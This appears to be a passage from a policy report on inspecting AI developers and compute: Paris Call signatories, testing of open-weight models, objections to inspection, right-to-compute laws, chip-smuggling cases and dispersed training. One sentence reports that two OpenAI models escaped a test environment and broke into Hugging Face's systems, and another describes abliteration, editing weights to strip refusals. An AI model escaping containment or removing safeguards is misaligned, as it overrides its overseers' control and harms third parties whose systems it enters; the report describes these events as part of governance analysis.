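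### The Paris Call and outside testing

More small developers than large ones signed the Paris call on AI in November 2026. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists ten companies that signed on 9 November. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI were the large ones. The others were Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Mistral, the open-model host Hugging Face, the Tokyo lab Sakana AI and the London AI video company Synthesia. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign.

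For most smaller signatories, the declaration comes closer to inspection than the Code of Practice does. Developers of frontier models commit to disclose known risks and, "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", to support testing by qualified independent evaluators. That wording gives developers a lot of discretion. Stanciuc notes that the text has no shared risk limits, and the French safety group CeSIA said it lacked teeth. A company that trains small models could also reasonably argue that it does not develop frontier models, so the testing commitment does not apply to it.

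The declaration's text was still changing after the ceremony. The Canadian version calls for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated a day later, adds "verification". It also lists more countries, including Britain and Japan, but no longer lists Sakana AI. Neither government explains the omission, which could be a clerical slip, so it doesn't show that Sakana withdrew when verification was added.

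Open-weight developers and the companies that host their models both agreed to a passage on the removal of safeguards, including by "abliteration", which means editing a model's weights so that it stops refusing requests. The signatories acknowledge the risk and the importance of addressing it while preserving the benefits of open-weight development. They do not say who should act, so an open-weight developer can sign without changing how it releases models.

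The companies that have gone furthest in accepting inspection let governments test their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to this with the US AI Safety Institute in August 2024, and both had far more staff to support the testers than a smaller lab has. Government testers can do much of their work on open-weight models without an agreement, because anyone can download the weights. Britain's AI Security Institute did not need the developers' consent to test two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and DeepSeek V4-Pro, for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

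A separate test of GLM-5.2 shows that a developer's signature on safety commitments can be a poor guide to how its models behave. The safety non-profit SaferAI gave the model offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks, and it refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Its developer, Z.ai, had signed the Seoul commitments two years earlier under its old name, Zhipu. Refusals matter less for an open model because users can remove them, but the result is hard to reconcile with a plan for managing misuse.

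Testing public weights can only partly replace inspection. It shows what a finished model can do, but not how the developer trained it, what data went in or which stronger models the developer has kept back. It also happens after release, too late for the findings to stop anyone from getting the model. Moonshot, for example, launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November. Between those dates, outsiders could use the model through Moonshot's service but not examine its weights.

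Moonshot itself measured the model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it before releasing the weights, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, a newsletter analysis of the launch (Maier, 2026). No European code or summit pledge on the lists above bound the company to do so. Counting signatures may therefore miss safety precautions that developers take, although an inspector would want to see the measurements, not just a description of them.

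The table compares the conduct of developers by size and openness. "Framework" means that METR's 2025 count included a safety framework from the company.

| Developer | Size and weights | EU Code of Practice | Seoul commitments | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | smaller, many open | signed | signed, no framework | signed |
| Cohere | smaller, some open | signed | signed, framework | signed |
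| Black Forest Labs | smaller, some open | signed | did not sign | signed |
| Aleph Alpha | smaller, some open | signed, two chapters | did not sign | did not sign |
| Hugging Face | smaller, open | not on the list | did not sign | signed |
| Z.ai | smaller, open | not on the list | signed, no framework | did not sign |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot | smaller, open | not on the list | did not sign | did not sign |
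| Meta | hyperscaler, open in 2025 | refused | signed, framework | did not sign |
| Amazon | hyperscaler, some open | signed | signed, framework | did not sign |
| Google | hyperscaler, some open | signed | signed, framework | did not sign |
| xAI | large, some open | safety chapter only | signed, framework | did not sign |
| OpenAI, Anthropic | large, mostly closed | signed | signed, framework | signed |

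Whether a company publishes its weights explains little of this pattern. Mistral and Black Forest Labs publish weights and signed both the code and the Paris Call, while DeepSeek and Moonshot publish weights and signed neither. Where a company is based and whom it sells to seem to matter more. Four of the seven smaller companies that signed the Paris Call had already signed the code, so the two lists are not independent evidence that smaller labs cooperate. Like the DNA companies that agreed to interviews, most of these companies expected to benefit from being seen to cooperate.

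Neoclouds, former crypto miners and universities are missing from both lists, but the pledges were for model developers, so their absence isn't evidence of whether they would accept inspection. The evidence on these groups is therefore limited to the security audits and reporting duties covered earlier, and nobody has asked most of them even to sign a pledge.

### How far open models are behind

An inspectorate that ranked targets by computing power would put most open-weight developers near the bottom, because they own few chips compared with the hyperscalers. The capability of their models is a better guide to their importance, and by several recent measurements the best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones.

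Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked for the first day a publicly available closed model had matched each open model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, a level Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

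The gap between open and closed models depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out, and the gap then grew by another 29 days because no open model overtook it. At release, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind and DeepSeek-R1 was 130, so Raschka's figures show no steady trend towards a smaller gap. The figures also cover only public models. Closed labs may have had equally strong models in private earlier, so the real gap is probably larger.

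Other measures show a similar gap in general ability and a longer one in hacking. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its index of overall capability. For cybersecurity, Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI published that finding in October, before the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out. The AI Security Institute measured a gap of four to seven months on its cyber tests, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

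If inspectors covered only the leading closed labs and found that a new model could help attackers break into power grids, they could keep that model off the market. If the lag between closed and open-weight models held, an open-weight developer outside the regime would publish a model with similar hacking ability about half a year later. Inspecting only the largest labs would therefore give operators time to repair the vulnerable systems, but would not restrict the capability permanently.

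Running such a model takes far less hardware than training it. Kimi K3, on which K3.1 Pro builds, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At four bits each, they take up 1,400 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of 18 H100s or one server with eight Nvidia B300 chips. Hundreds of cloud providers and universities own that much hardware, so inspectors who missed the release could not make up for it by visiting the places where people run the model.

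Open-weight models would fall further behind closed ones if closed labs hid their methods better or if open-weight developers ran short of chips. The gap would shrink if inspection applied only to closed labs and slowed them down. The leading labs would then have less reason to accept inspection, since each month of delay would move customers towards models that nobody had inspected. Large labs therefore have their own interest in putting open-weight developers under the same rules, much as large chemical companies wanted inspectors at everyone's plants.

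Inspecting an open-weight model is only useful before its weights go online, so inspectors would need access to the unreleased model. This is the step that smaller developers have the least experience with and that their pledges describe most vaguely. Developers with a strong commercial reason to cooperate, like Mistral or Cohere, might agree if the test were quick and confidential. Others object to requiring anyone to get approval before publishing a model.

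## Why some open-weight developers reject inspection on principle

In July 2026, after reports that US officials might stop American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, technology companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026). Microsoft led the effort, and 235 companies had signed by early August (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026). The first 25 signers included Hugging Face, Mistral, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the American lab Reflection AI, but not Nous Research, EleutherAI, Prime Intellect or the Allen Institute for AI, which also publish models. The letter is therefore mainly evidence of what companies with investors and business customers think.

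The signers were arguing against bans and early restrictions. Nobody had asked them to admit inspectors, and some of their arguments apply to inspection better than others.

### Inspection would entrench a few large firms

Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer who left Meta to start a company, makes the competition argument bluntly. The CFA Institute (2026) quotes him as advising "Do not regulate research and development", because doing so creates "regulatory capture by big tech", meaning rules that serve the largest companies. According to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*, he believes companies like Anthropic stoke fear to shut out open competitors.

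*Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, a June 2026 Interconnects op-ed, calls Anthropic and OpenAI a duopoly and open models the only counterweight to it. Reflection's chief executive makes a similar point about customers, saying that "the only way to own intelligence is, by definition, if it's open" (Constantin, 2026, *Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2*).

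Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in a company post that Anthropic had never sought a ban on open-weight models. He wants mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and welcomes industry proposals to exempt less capable ones, such as those from start-ups and universities. This answers the objection for most small developers. But the exemption depends on a model's capability, not on who made it, so a small lab with a model close to the frontier would face the same tests as Anthropic, with far fewer staff to handle them. Forkast, a news site, says the plan favours established companies.

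Websites moved towards the largest vendors after the GDPR, but the 1997 warning that chemical inspections would crush small firms proved exaggerated. Artzi, an academic whose research depends on open models, writes in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that it is easy to imagine that certification is simpler with a stable group of large companies. An understaffed inspectorate might therefore come to prefer a concentrated market even if nobody lobbied for one.

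### Outsiders can already examine published weights

The signers of the July letter argue that open weights let many people find flaws and build safeguards, while closed models can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. A good example for their case came in July 2026, when two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* cites the intrusion to argue that a closed model's guardrails can prevent defenders from using it to find and patch security holes. Mark Zuckerberg writes in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* that Hugging Face relied on open models for its repairs.

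Amodei doubts that wide access always helps defenders more than attackers. A capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while vaccines and other defences would take years to deploy. He wants models tested before release to settle such questions.

Weights also show only part of how a developer made a model. Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026) calls for fully open models instead. Hugging Face drew a similar distinction in its 2025 comments on the US government's AI Action Plan, writing that models with open training data and procedures "can support the most extensive safety certifications" (VentureBeat, *Hugging Face submits open source blueprint*). A developer that publishes only weights does not meet that standard of openness.

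Outside scrutiny also has little effect if nobody can act on it. Forkast reports that British and American government testers flagged Kimi K3's hacking abilities, and Moonshot released the model a few days later.

### The costs fall on those least able to pay

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, complains that the GDPR, the AI Act and European data and copyright laws cover similar topics but require different documentation. In Paperjam's *Luxembourg held up as an example by Arthur Mensch*, he says Mistral has a five-person compliance team. He considers this manageable for a company worth €12 billion but much harder for a start-up.

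At the staff costs in the earlier model, five people would cost $670,000 to $1 million a year, or 13% to 20% of the budget of a start-up that spends $5 million a year. Matt Perault, head of AI policy at a16z, says in the Technology Policy Institute's *Little Tech, Big Challenges* that money spent on compliance takes engineers away from the product. "Little Tech" is a16z's name for start-ups that compete with the largest companies.

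Governments could pay much of this cost. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has completed more than 40 model assessments, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews*. a16z itself proposes a public institute that would give start-ups affordable computing power and evaluation tools, in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* (Ramaswamy and Perault, 2026). An inspectorate could also accept documents a developer has already prepared for another law, which would directly address Mensch's complaint.

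Even if the tests were paid for, developers would still have to wait for them. Zuckerberg warns that delaying American releases by even a month could let foreign labs get ahead. The $5 million start-up would spend about $420,000 on running costs during a month's delay, possibly with nothing new to sell.

### Publishing a model is speech or research

A subsidy would not satisfy people who think that publishing a model should not require anyone's permission. In a June 2026 speech at the United Nations, LeCun compared limiting access to AI with limiting the printing press in the 15th century and called it "medieval obscurantism" (transcribed in Belshaw, 2026, *On the importance of Open Source AI*). Nous Research, an American developer of open models, describes its mission as advancing human rights and supports the "unrestricted availability and use" of such models.

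A US federal appeals court gave this view some support in 2000, when it held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It is unclear whether this protection covers model weights, which are billions or trillions of numbers that people don't read.

A related argument is that governments should punish harmful uses and leave development alone. In 2023 Mensch compared language models to the C programming language (statement reproduced in Willison, 2023). He argued that governments ban malware but do not regulate C, even though people can write malware in it. Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, observes that no single law regulates how companies build computers.

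The Chemical Weapons Convention instead tries to prevent attacks, because punishing an attacker afterwards is a poor remedy for mass deaths. Whether AI calls for the same approach depends on how much a model adds to what an attacker could already do, and testing models is a better way to measure this than comparing them to chemical weapons.

Inspection can also be required without giving inspectors the power to block a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed American framework under which CAISI would have to evaluate models before release but could not block them, and developers could release anyway if CAISI missed its deadline. But American courts are very reluctant to let the government stop publication in advance, so giving CAISI a veto would give developers their best legal argument against the framework.

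### After release there is nothing left to inspect

Developers and their critics agree about what happens after weights are released. The signers of the July letter concede that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* adds that thousands of versions without safeguards already circulate.

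Ramaswamy and Perault call any duty to revoke a licence a ban in disguise, because nobody can revoke an open licence. The Centre instead concludes that open-weight models need special rules.

Governments can restrict a closed model after its launch. The US government limited access to Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, and Anthropic restored the model worldwide on 1 July after officials lifted the limits, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. No order could have retrieved Kimi K3 from everyone who had downloaded it. The best reply to the objection is therefore that inspectors should do most of their work before release.

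| Stage | What inspectors could check | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | training compute, dangerous abilities, stronger models the developer has kept back | the developer must disclose that the model exists |
| At release | whether the public file matches the one they tested | useless if the developer skipped the test |
| After release | the public copy's abilities, surviving training records, work on the next model | nobody can recall the copies |

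Before release, inspectors could check the developer's reported training compute against its cloud provider's bills. They could also test the model much as CAISI tests closed ones. SecureWorld reports that developers sometimes give CAISI versions with reduced safeguards so that it can look for national-security risks. For an open-weight model, that version is the most important one to test, because users can remove the safeguards themselves. Inspectors should also train the model further on hazardous material, as an attacker might.

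Zuckerberg has proposed that leading labs share intermediate checkpoints (saved copies of an unfinished model) with the government. Inspectors could then spread their work over the training run, leaving less for the end.

Checking that the released weights match the inspected ones would be quick. Inspectors would compute a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file, for the weights they tested, and anyone could compare it with the hash of the public download. Changing a single parameter changes the hash. Hashing Kimi K3's 1,400 gigabytes would take 23 minutes at one gigabyte per second. The developer would have to submit the exact file it planned to publish, since compressing the weights later would also change the hash.

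After a developer releases a model, the most useful check is whether it is already training a stronger one. Inspectors could also examine how the developer trained the released model, if it kept the records.

Some projects would have no single developer to inspect. Under LeCun's Project Tapestry, partners around the world are to train a shared model on their own machines and exchange only parameters. Partners need no authorisation to join. Inspectors would have to visit each partner or rely on whoever combined the results.

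### What the objectors would accept

Most of these critics accept some form of oversight. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) told the sponsor of SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest models, that they supported its goals but wanted changes to protect open-source developers.

| Critic | Objects to | Accepts or offers |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | SB 1047 as drafted | safety certification for fully transparent models |
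| EleutherAI | SB 1047 as drafted | the bill's goals |
| a16z | bans, and liability for other people's misuse | disclosure by whoever first trains a model; penalties for harmful use |
| LeCun | rules on research and development | rules on deployed products |
| Meta | a rigid review timetable | early government access to unfinished models |

Only the offers from Hugging Face and Meta would let outsiders examine more than a finished public model. Under its offer, Meta could still release on its own schedule. Nous Research's commitment to unrestricted availability seems incompatible with any test that could delay a release.

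### Right-to-compute laws

Opponents of AI regulation have also tried to write their objections into law. Montana Governor Greg Gianforte signed a right-to-compute bill, requested by legislator Daniel Zolnikov, on 16 April 2025 (Montana Free Press, *2025 Capitol Tracker*, 2025). *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America*, published by the James Madison Institute, a think tank that supports such laws, calls Montana the first jurisdiction in the world to pass one.

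The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) derives the right to own and use computing resources from the state constitution's protections for property and free expression. It requires any government restriction on lawful use to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. Under the legislature's *Definitions* (2025), such an interest must be "of the highest order" in protecting the public, with no less restrictive way to achieve it. The burden of justification is therefore on the state rather than the computer's owner.

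The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group that drafts model bills for state legislators, promotes its own version of a right-to-compute law and made it one of its priority policies for 2026. ALEC Action's *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* said that New Hampshire would be the second state to pass such a law. NetChoice, a technology trade group, also supported the bill, arguing that heavy compliance burdens can amount to bans even when a ban isn't the goal. The bill passed a House committee 15–0 and then the full House in March 2026, but the Senate sent it for further study in May, according to the New Hampshire General Court's *relative to the right to compute* (2026).

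Montana's law could obstruct a state inspection scheme, depending on what the scheme required. Counting chips restricts neither owning nor using them, so it might not trigger the law's test. A cap on training restricts use, so the state would have to show that no milder measure would work. The legislature could write an exception into a later statute, although a court might still apply the constitutional rights behind the law.

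State laws would not block a federal inspection law, because the US Constitution places federal statutes and treaties above them. But Congress would have to write the law clearly. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court refused to apply the chemical weapons statute to a woman who had tried to poison a rival, because Congress had not clearly meant to cover such a local crime. The owner of a small cluster could make a similar argument against a vague AI statute.

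The federal government also cannot order state officials to carry out its programmes. This limit would matter little if federal staff escorted the inspectors, as they do at chemical plants. Some opponents of state AI rules have themselves argued for federal control. a16z's *Who Regulates AI* argues that Congress governs the national AI market. That view would help open-weight developers against a strict California law, but it would also allow Congress to override Montana's law.

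### What objectors did later

Mistral's record is the best documented. Mensch opposed regulating language models in 2023, and the company asked for a delay to the AI Act before it signed the EU's Code of Practice. Mensch has since called the Act far from ideal but "in a workable state", according to MLex's *EU's AI regulation is far from ideal but is 'workable'*.

Five companies that opposed early restrictions on open models in the July letter promised four months later, in the Paris Call of November 2026, to support outside testing where appropriate. They were Black Forest Labs, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, half of the ten companies that signed the Call. A year after refusing the EU code, Meta was offering the US government unfinished models.

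Critics of regulation often predict that companies will leave. The AI Alliance, a coalition of open-source developers, said New York's RAISE Act risked driving talent and investment elsewhere, but the Act is not yet in force. During the debate on SB 1047, members of Congress warned that companies might incorporate outside California or withhold models from the state. The bill's supporters replied in *Setting the Record Straight* that Silicon Valley's history did not support this. The governor vetoed the bill, so the prediction was never tested.

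Some companies have withheld products or relocated in response to other regulations. In 2024 Meta withheld its Llama models that could process images from the European Union, citing unpredictable regulation, but continued to release text-only models there. When China banned Bitcoin mining in 2021, many miners shipped their machines to the United States and Kazakhstan within months. Operators can therefore move hardware quickly, but inspection would give them less reason to leave than a ban, because they could keep operating.

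The companies that objected and then cooperated mostly sell to businesses and governments, so they had something to lose by refusing. Their conduct is a poor guide to how Nous Research or EleutherAI would respond, since neither has faced a comparable test. The kind of objection a developer makes may predict its response better than how strongly it objects. EleutherAI asked for changes to a bill and Mistral asked for more time, which implies that both could accept some version of the rule. A developer that rejects any restriction on publishing has made no such concession, so its refusal should be taken more literally.

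### Which objections apply to companies that only rent out chips

A neocloud can raise almost the same objections about cost and competition as an open-weight developer. But it cannot claim that outsiders already examine its work, because its data halls are closed to the public, or that nothing is left to inspect, because its chips stay in racks where an inspector can count them.

Free-speech law gives a neocloud little protection because it rents out machines and publishes nothing. Right-to-compute laws protect it better because they cover owning computers as well as using them. But if inspectors demanded to read tenants' code, tenants who develop open-weight models could object on free-speech grounds, and the neocloud might back them to avoid losing their business. Those tenants would have much less reason to object if inspectors only counted chips.

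## Documented cases of hidden chips, hidden customers and dispersed training

Some companies have hidden AI chips from governments. Nearly all the known cases involve American export controls, which have restricted sales of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China since 2022. The controls also gave Chinese companies a reason to rent chips in other countries. Renting them was lawful until November 2026 and is not evasion.

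### Smuggling cases in the United States and Singapore

In October 2025 a Houston company, Hao Global, and its owner pleaded guilty to smuggling. They and others exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Investigators seized more than $50 million in Nvidia hardware and cash. In December 2025 the Department also announced charges, then unproven, against two other businessmen. The announcement does not explain how investigators found the scheme.

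$160 million would buy roughly 5,100 H100s at about $31,000 each, the 2025 price implied by the MIRI draft treaty. That is a sizeable cluster for a neocloud, but less than 2% of the 300,000 H100-equivalents at the low end of Epoch AI's smuggling estimate.

The Trump administration had charged 17 people in six investigations over alleged chip smuggling worth billions of dollars, according to a joint statement by the Justice and Commerce Departments (Department of Justice, 2026). Two billion dollars would buy about 64,000 H100s, and five billion about 160,000, which is roughly half of Epoch AI's lowest estimate of the number smuggled. Unless Epoch AI's estimate is far too high, prosecutors have so far dealt with a minority of the smuggling.

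Singapore has prosecuted a separate group of companies over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. An anonymous tip-off started the investigation, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026), and police had charged five people and six companies by November 2026. The latest charges concern 917 servers that two firms bought in 41 transactions. EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026) dates the purchases from May 2024 to February 2025, the month police announced the first arrests. If each server held eight chips, a common design, the total was about 7,300 chips.

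*Nvidia chips case* (Chua, 2026) reports that the servers in a Singapore fraud case came from the American makers Dell and Super Micro and went on to Malaysia. Police don't yet know, or haven't said, where they ended up. Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, so prosecutors charged the companies under its own law with fraud in buying the servers. An AI inspectorate would have the same difficulty in any country where making a false declaration to inspectors was not a crime.

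### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, is the case closest to a neocloud and by far the largest. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026) reports that it has bought $4.6 billion to $4.8 billion of Nvidia hardware since 2023, including more than 136,000 chips. No court has found that any of these chips went to China illegally.

| Date | Event |
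|---|---|
| 2024 | The US Commerce Department opens an investigation after noticing suspicious activity |
| February 2025 | Singapore's police and customs open their own |
| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for its sales records |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list; American officials visit the company and interview its chief executive |
| November 2025 | Malaysian trade records show Megaspeed importing at least 17,544 more Nvidia chips |
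| February 2026 | Singapore finds too little evidence to charge the chief executive |
| November 2026 | The United States puts Megaspeed and six other companies on a trade blacklist |

The June 2025 visit is the closest recorded case to an on-site inspection of a smaller AI cloud. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) describes it as a voluntary check with the chief executive present. Megaspeed therefore let inspectors in while two governments suspected it of serious offences. Neither government has published what the inspectors found. Singapore's police later concluded that the chief executive had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role in the company. They issued a warning and barred her from returning.

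The two governments were also slow to help each other. Singapore learned of the American investigation only through the visit, four months after starting its own. It then repeatedly asked the United States for help getting information from Super Micro, and says it received little. Prosecutors have separately charged a co-founder of Super Micro, so an inspectorate could not assume every supplier would volunteer its documents.

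Nvidia's records were incomplete too. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays Bloomberg's finding that Nvidia's count of the chips its hardware partners had sold to Megaspeed was 50,000 too low, a shortfall larger than most neoclouds' entire stock. Nvidia had also told Washington that it had visited eight data-centre operators in connection with Megaspeed, but two of them said they had none of its hardware. A register of AI chips would therefore need the server makers' sales records as well as Nvidia's, and somebody would have to reconcile them.

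Accounts of the American investigation of Megaspeed conflict. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in*, The New York Times reported that the investigation stalled after Nvidia's lawyer intervened. The Department of Justice replied eight days later that it had taken over the criminal side after the visit. In October 2025, Senator Tom Cotton's office publicly asked Commerce, in *Cotton to Lutnick* (2025), to investigate Megaspeed, which Commerce had been investigating since the year before. *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal* (Revell, 2026) reported the blacklisting, which came 17 months after the visit on either account.

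Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) quotes the rule's reason for the blacklisting, a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diverting chips, and notes that the rule does not say any diversion occurred. The companies now need a licence to obtain anything covered by American export controls, and officials will normally refuse one. Singapore's prime minister said the country's own investigation would continue, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026).

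### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could use chips without smuggling them by renting them abroad. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that INF Tech, an AI company in Shanghai, had secured the use of about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, equivalent to about 5,700 H100s by Epoch AI's conversion. A deal that size would now need a licence under the American remote-access rule, whose limit is equivalent to about 750 H100s.

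INF Tech's deal suggests that customers will seek arrangements that the rules don't cover, and that providers will be ready to offer them. Because the deal broke no rule, it doesn't show whether the data centre's owner would lie to an inspector. A chip count would not have exposed a rental like this one, because the chips were where their owner would have declared them. An inspector would have learned about the Chinese customer only from the contract or the customer log.

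### How an inspectorate could find undeclared clusters

Scher and Thiergart would concentrate on tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres. They argue that the supply chain for advanced chips is relatively easy to monitor because few companies make them, whereas a secret building may be hard to find. Inspectors would locate each chip once, at the factory or through a declaration and a visit, and then monitor it with cameras or with location checks built into the chip.

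The plan requires governments to prevent smuggling, but if Epoch AI's lowest estimate is right, 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents were already outside any register by the end of 2025. Gathered in one place, they could perform 10<sup>25</sup> training operations in about a day. They are almost certainly spread over many owners, but an inspectorate would still have to find them without relying on sales records.

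To find hidden clusters, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* relies on whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies, with satellite images and public information only as supplements. Whistleblower programmes are simple and could start early, but their success depends on how many people know about a cluster and how loyal they are. The table compares these methods with what happened in the known cases.

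| Method | In the known cases | Against a hidden cluster of 100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Sales records of chip and server makers | could have flagged large buyers for a visit; incomplete for Megaspeed | useful until the chips change hands |
| Customs records | showed Megaspeed's later imports | weak, since a small shipment does not stand out |
| Electricity use | little help without knowing where to look | very weak |
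| Satellite images | could show whether a large declared site exists | none |
| Tip-offs | started the Singapore server case | depends on the few people who know |
| Visits to buyers | could have shown whether chips had arrived; one visit did not settle the Megaspeed case | useful only with an address |

A routine visit to the stated buyer might have exposed the Houston and Singapore schemes sooner, because a company that has passed on its chips can't show them to an inspector. The visit would have had to come quickly, since both schemes lasted less than a year. By comparison, a chemical plant in Britain can expect inspectors about once every 19 years. An AI inspectorate would do better to visit new buyers soon after a large delivery than to wait until they are selected at random.

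Power use and satellite images work best for finding sites that are too large to hide. At Epoch AI's ratio of 864 H100-equivalents per megawatt, a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 12 megawatts, which a utility would notice. A cluster of 100 draws about 116 kilowatts, as much as about 95 American homes. Its 13 servers would fit in the back room of a building that looks like any other office or workshop from above.

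Insiders are also more likely to expose larger operations, because more people know about them. Suppose that everyone who knows about a hidden cluster has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. With *n* people, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.98<sup>*n*</sup>, or about 10% for five people, 64% for 50 and 98% for 200. In the earlier cost model, a provider with 1,000 chips would comply once its chance of being caught rose above about 10%, so it would be close to complying even if only five people knew. The 2% is a guess, and the chances may not be independent, since people who profit from a secret may all stay silent.

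*Verifying International Agreements on AI* avoids part of this difficulty by limiting its scope to activity that uses thousands of chips for several months. A regime with that scope would not need to find a 100-chip cluster unless it was part of a larger operation.

### Training runs spread over many sites

The chips that train a large model normally sit side by side and exchange updates over very fast cables after every step. Some developers have found ways for distant groups of chips to work separately for longer, then exchange compressed updates over the ordinary internet. Prime Intellect, an American start-up, trained its 10-billion-parameter INTELLECT-1 this way in late 2024, on machines in several countries. Nous Research trained a 15-billion-parameter model the same way that December, using chips that partner companies supplied. In early 2026 Covenant AI finished Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter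 model trained by participants who could join without anyone's approval.

A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token (a word or part of a word) of training text. Both INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B trained on roughly a trillion tokens. The last column of the table shows how many H100s at a single site could do the same work in 100 days, on the assumptions used earlier.

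| Run | Training compute (operations) | H100s for 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 17 |
| Covenant-72B | about 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 140 |
| DeepSeek-R1, trained conventionally | 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 1,200 |
| A run at 10<sup>26</sup> | 10<sup>26</sup> | 29,000 |

Training Covenant-72B took about a two-hundredth of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Some of Anthropic's frontier models took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup>, so the gap between Covenant-72B and a current frontier model may be somewhat less than 200-fold. The run used about a twentieth of the compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk. But it reached about half the level at which the MIRI draft would ban training outright, and even the much smaller INTELLECT-1 would have needed approval under that draft.

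Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the largest training runs over the internet had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, while frontier runs had grown about fivefold a year. Starting from Covenant-72B, another two years of twentyfold growth would take internet runs past 10<sup>26</sup> operations in early 2028. The trend is unlikely to last that long, because it began with tiny experiments, which are easy to scale up, and the next steps require contributors to find tens of thousands of chips that could otherwise be rented out.

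Prime Intellect, Nous Research and Covenant AI announced their dispersed training runs, welcomed attention and broke no rule, so these are not cases of evasion. The runs show that the technique works at a modest scale, but not whether anyone would use it to get around a treaty. A run that recruits strangers is hard to keep secret because inspectors could join it. Inspectors would have more trouble detecting a run shared by a few companies that already trusted one another, each with a cluster of several thousand chips.

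Scher and Thiergart therefore doubt that an inspectorate could safely ignore small sites. Even if every owner were honest about its hardware and the chip count at each site were correct, the counts would not show that the sites were working on one model. To find that out, inspectors would need to see network traffic or usage logs, or question the company that combined the updates. In an open project, that company is the obvious one to make responsible for a declaration, because individual contributors may be too small to have any duty and may not know the size of the whole run.

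### What the known cases leave out

Investigators found these cases because they were looking for chips on their way to China. They had no reason to look for American universities or neoclouds with undisclosed clusters, because not disclosing a cluster was legal, so the lack of such cases doesn't show that these organisations were open about what they had. Most of the schemes they found were also big enough to leave a trail of payments and shipments, or involved enough people for one of them to talk. Smaller and more careful schemes are probably missing from the record, and nobody knows how many there are.

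The motive for hiding was also different in these cases. An export control shuts certain customers out completely, so a Chinese buyer that wanted to own the newest chips had to break the rules or find someone who would. An operator that accepts inspection can keep its chips and go on serving its customers, so it has much less to gain from hiding, at least where inspectors only count hardware. A cap on training would create a motive closer to the one under an export control.

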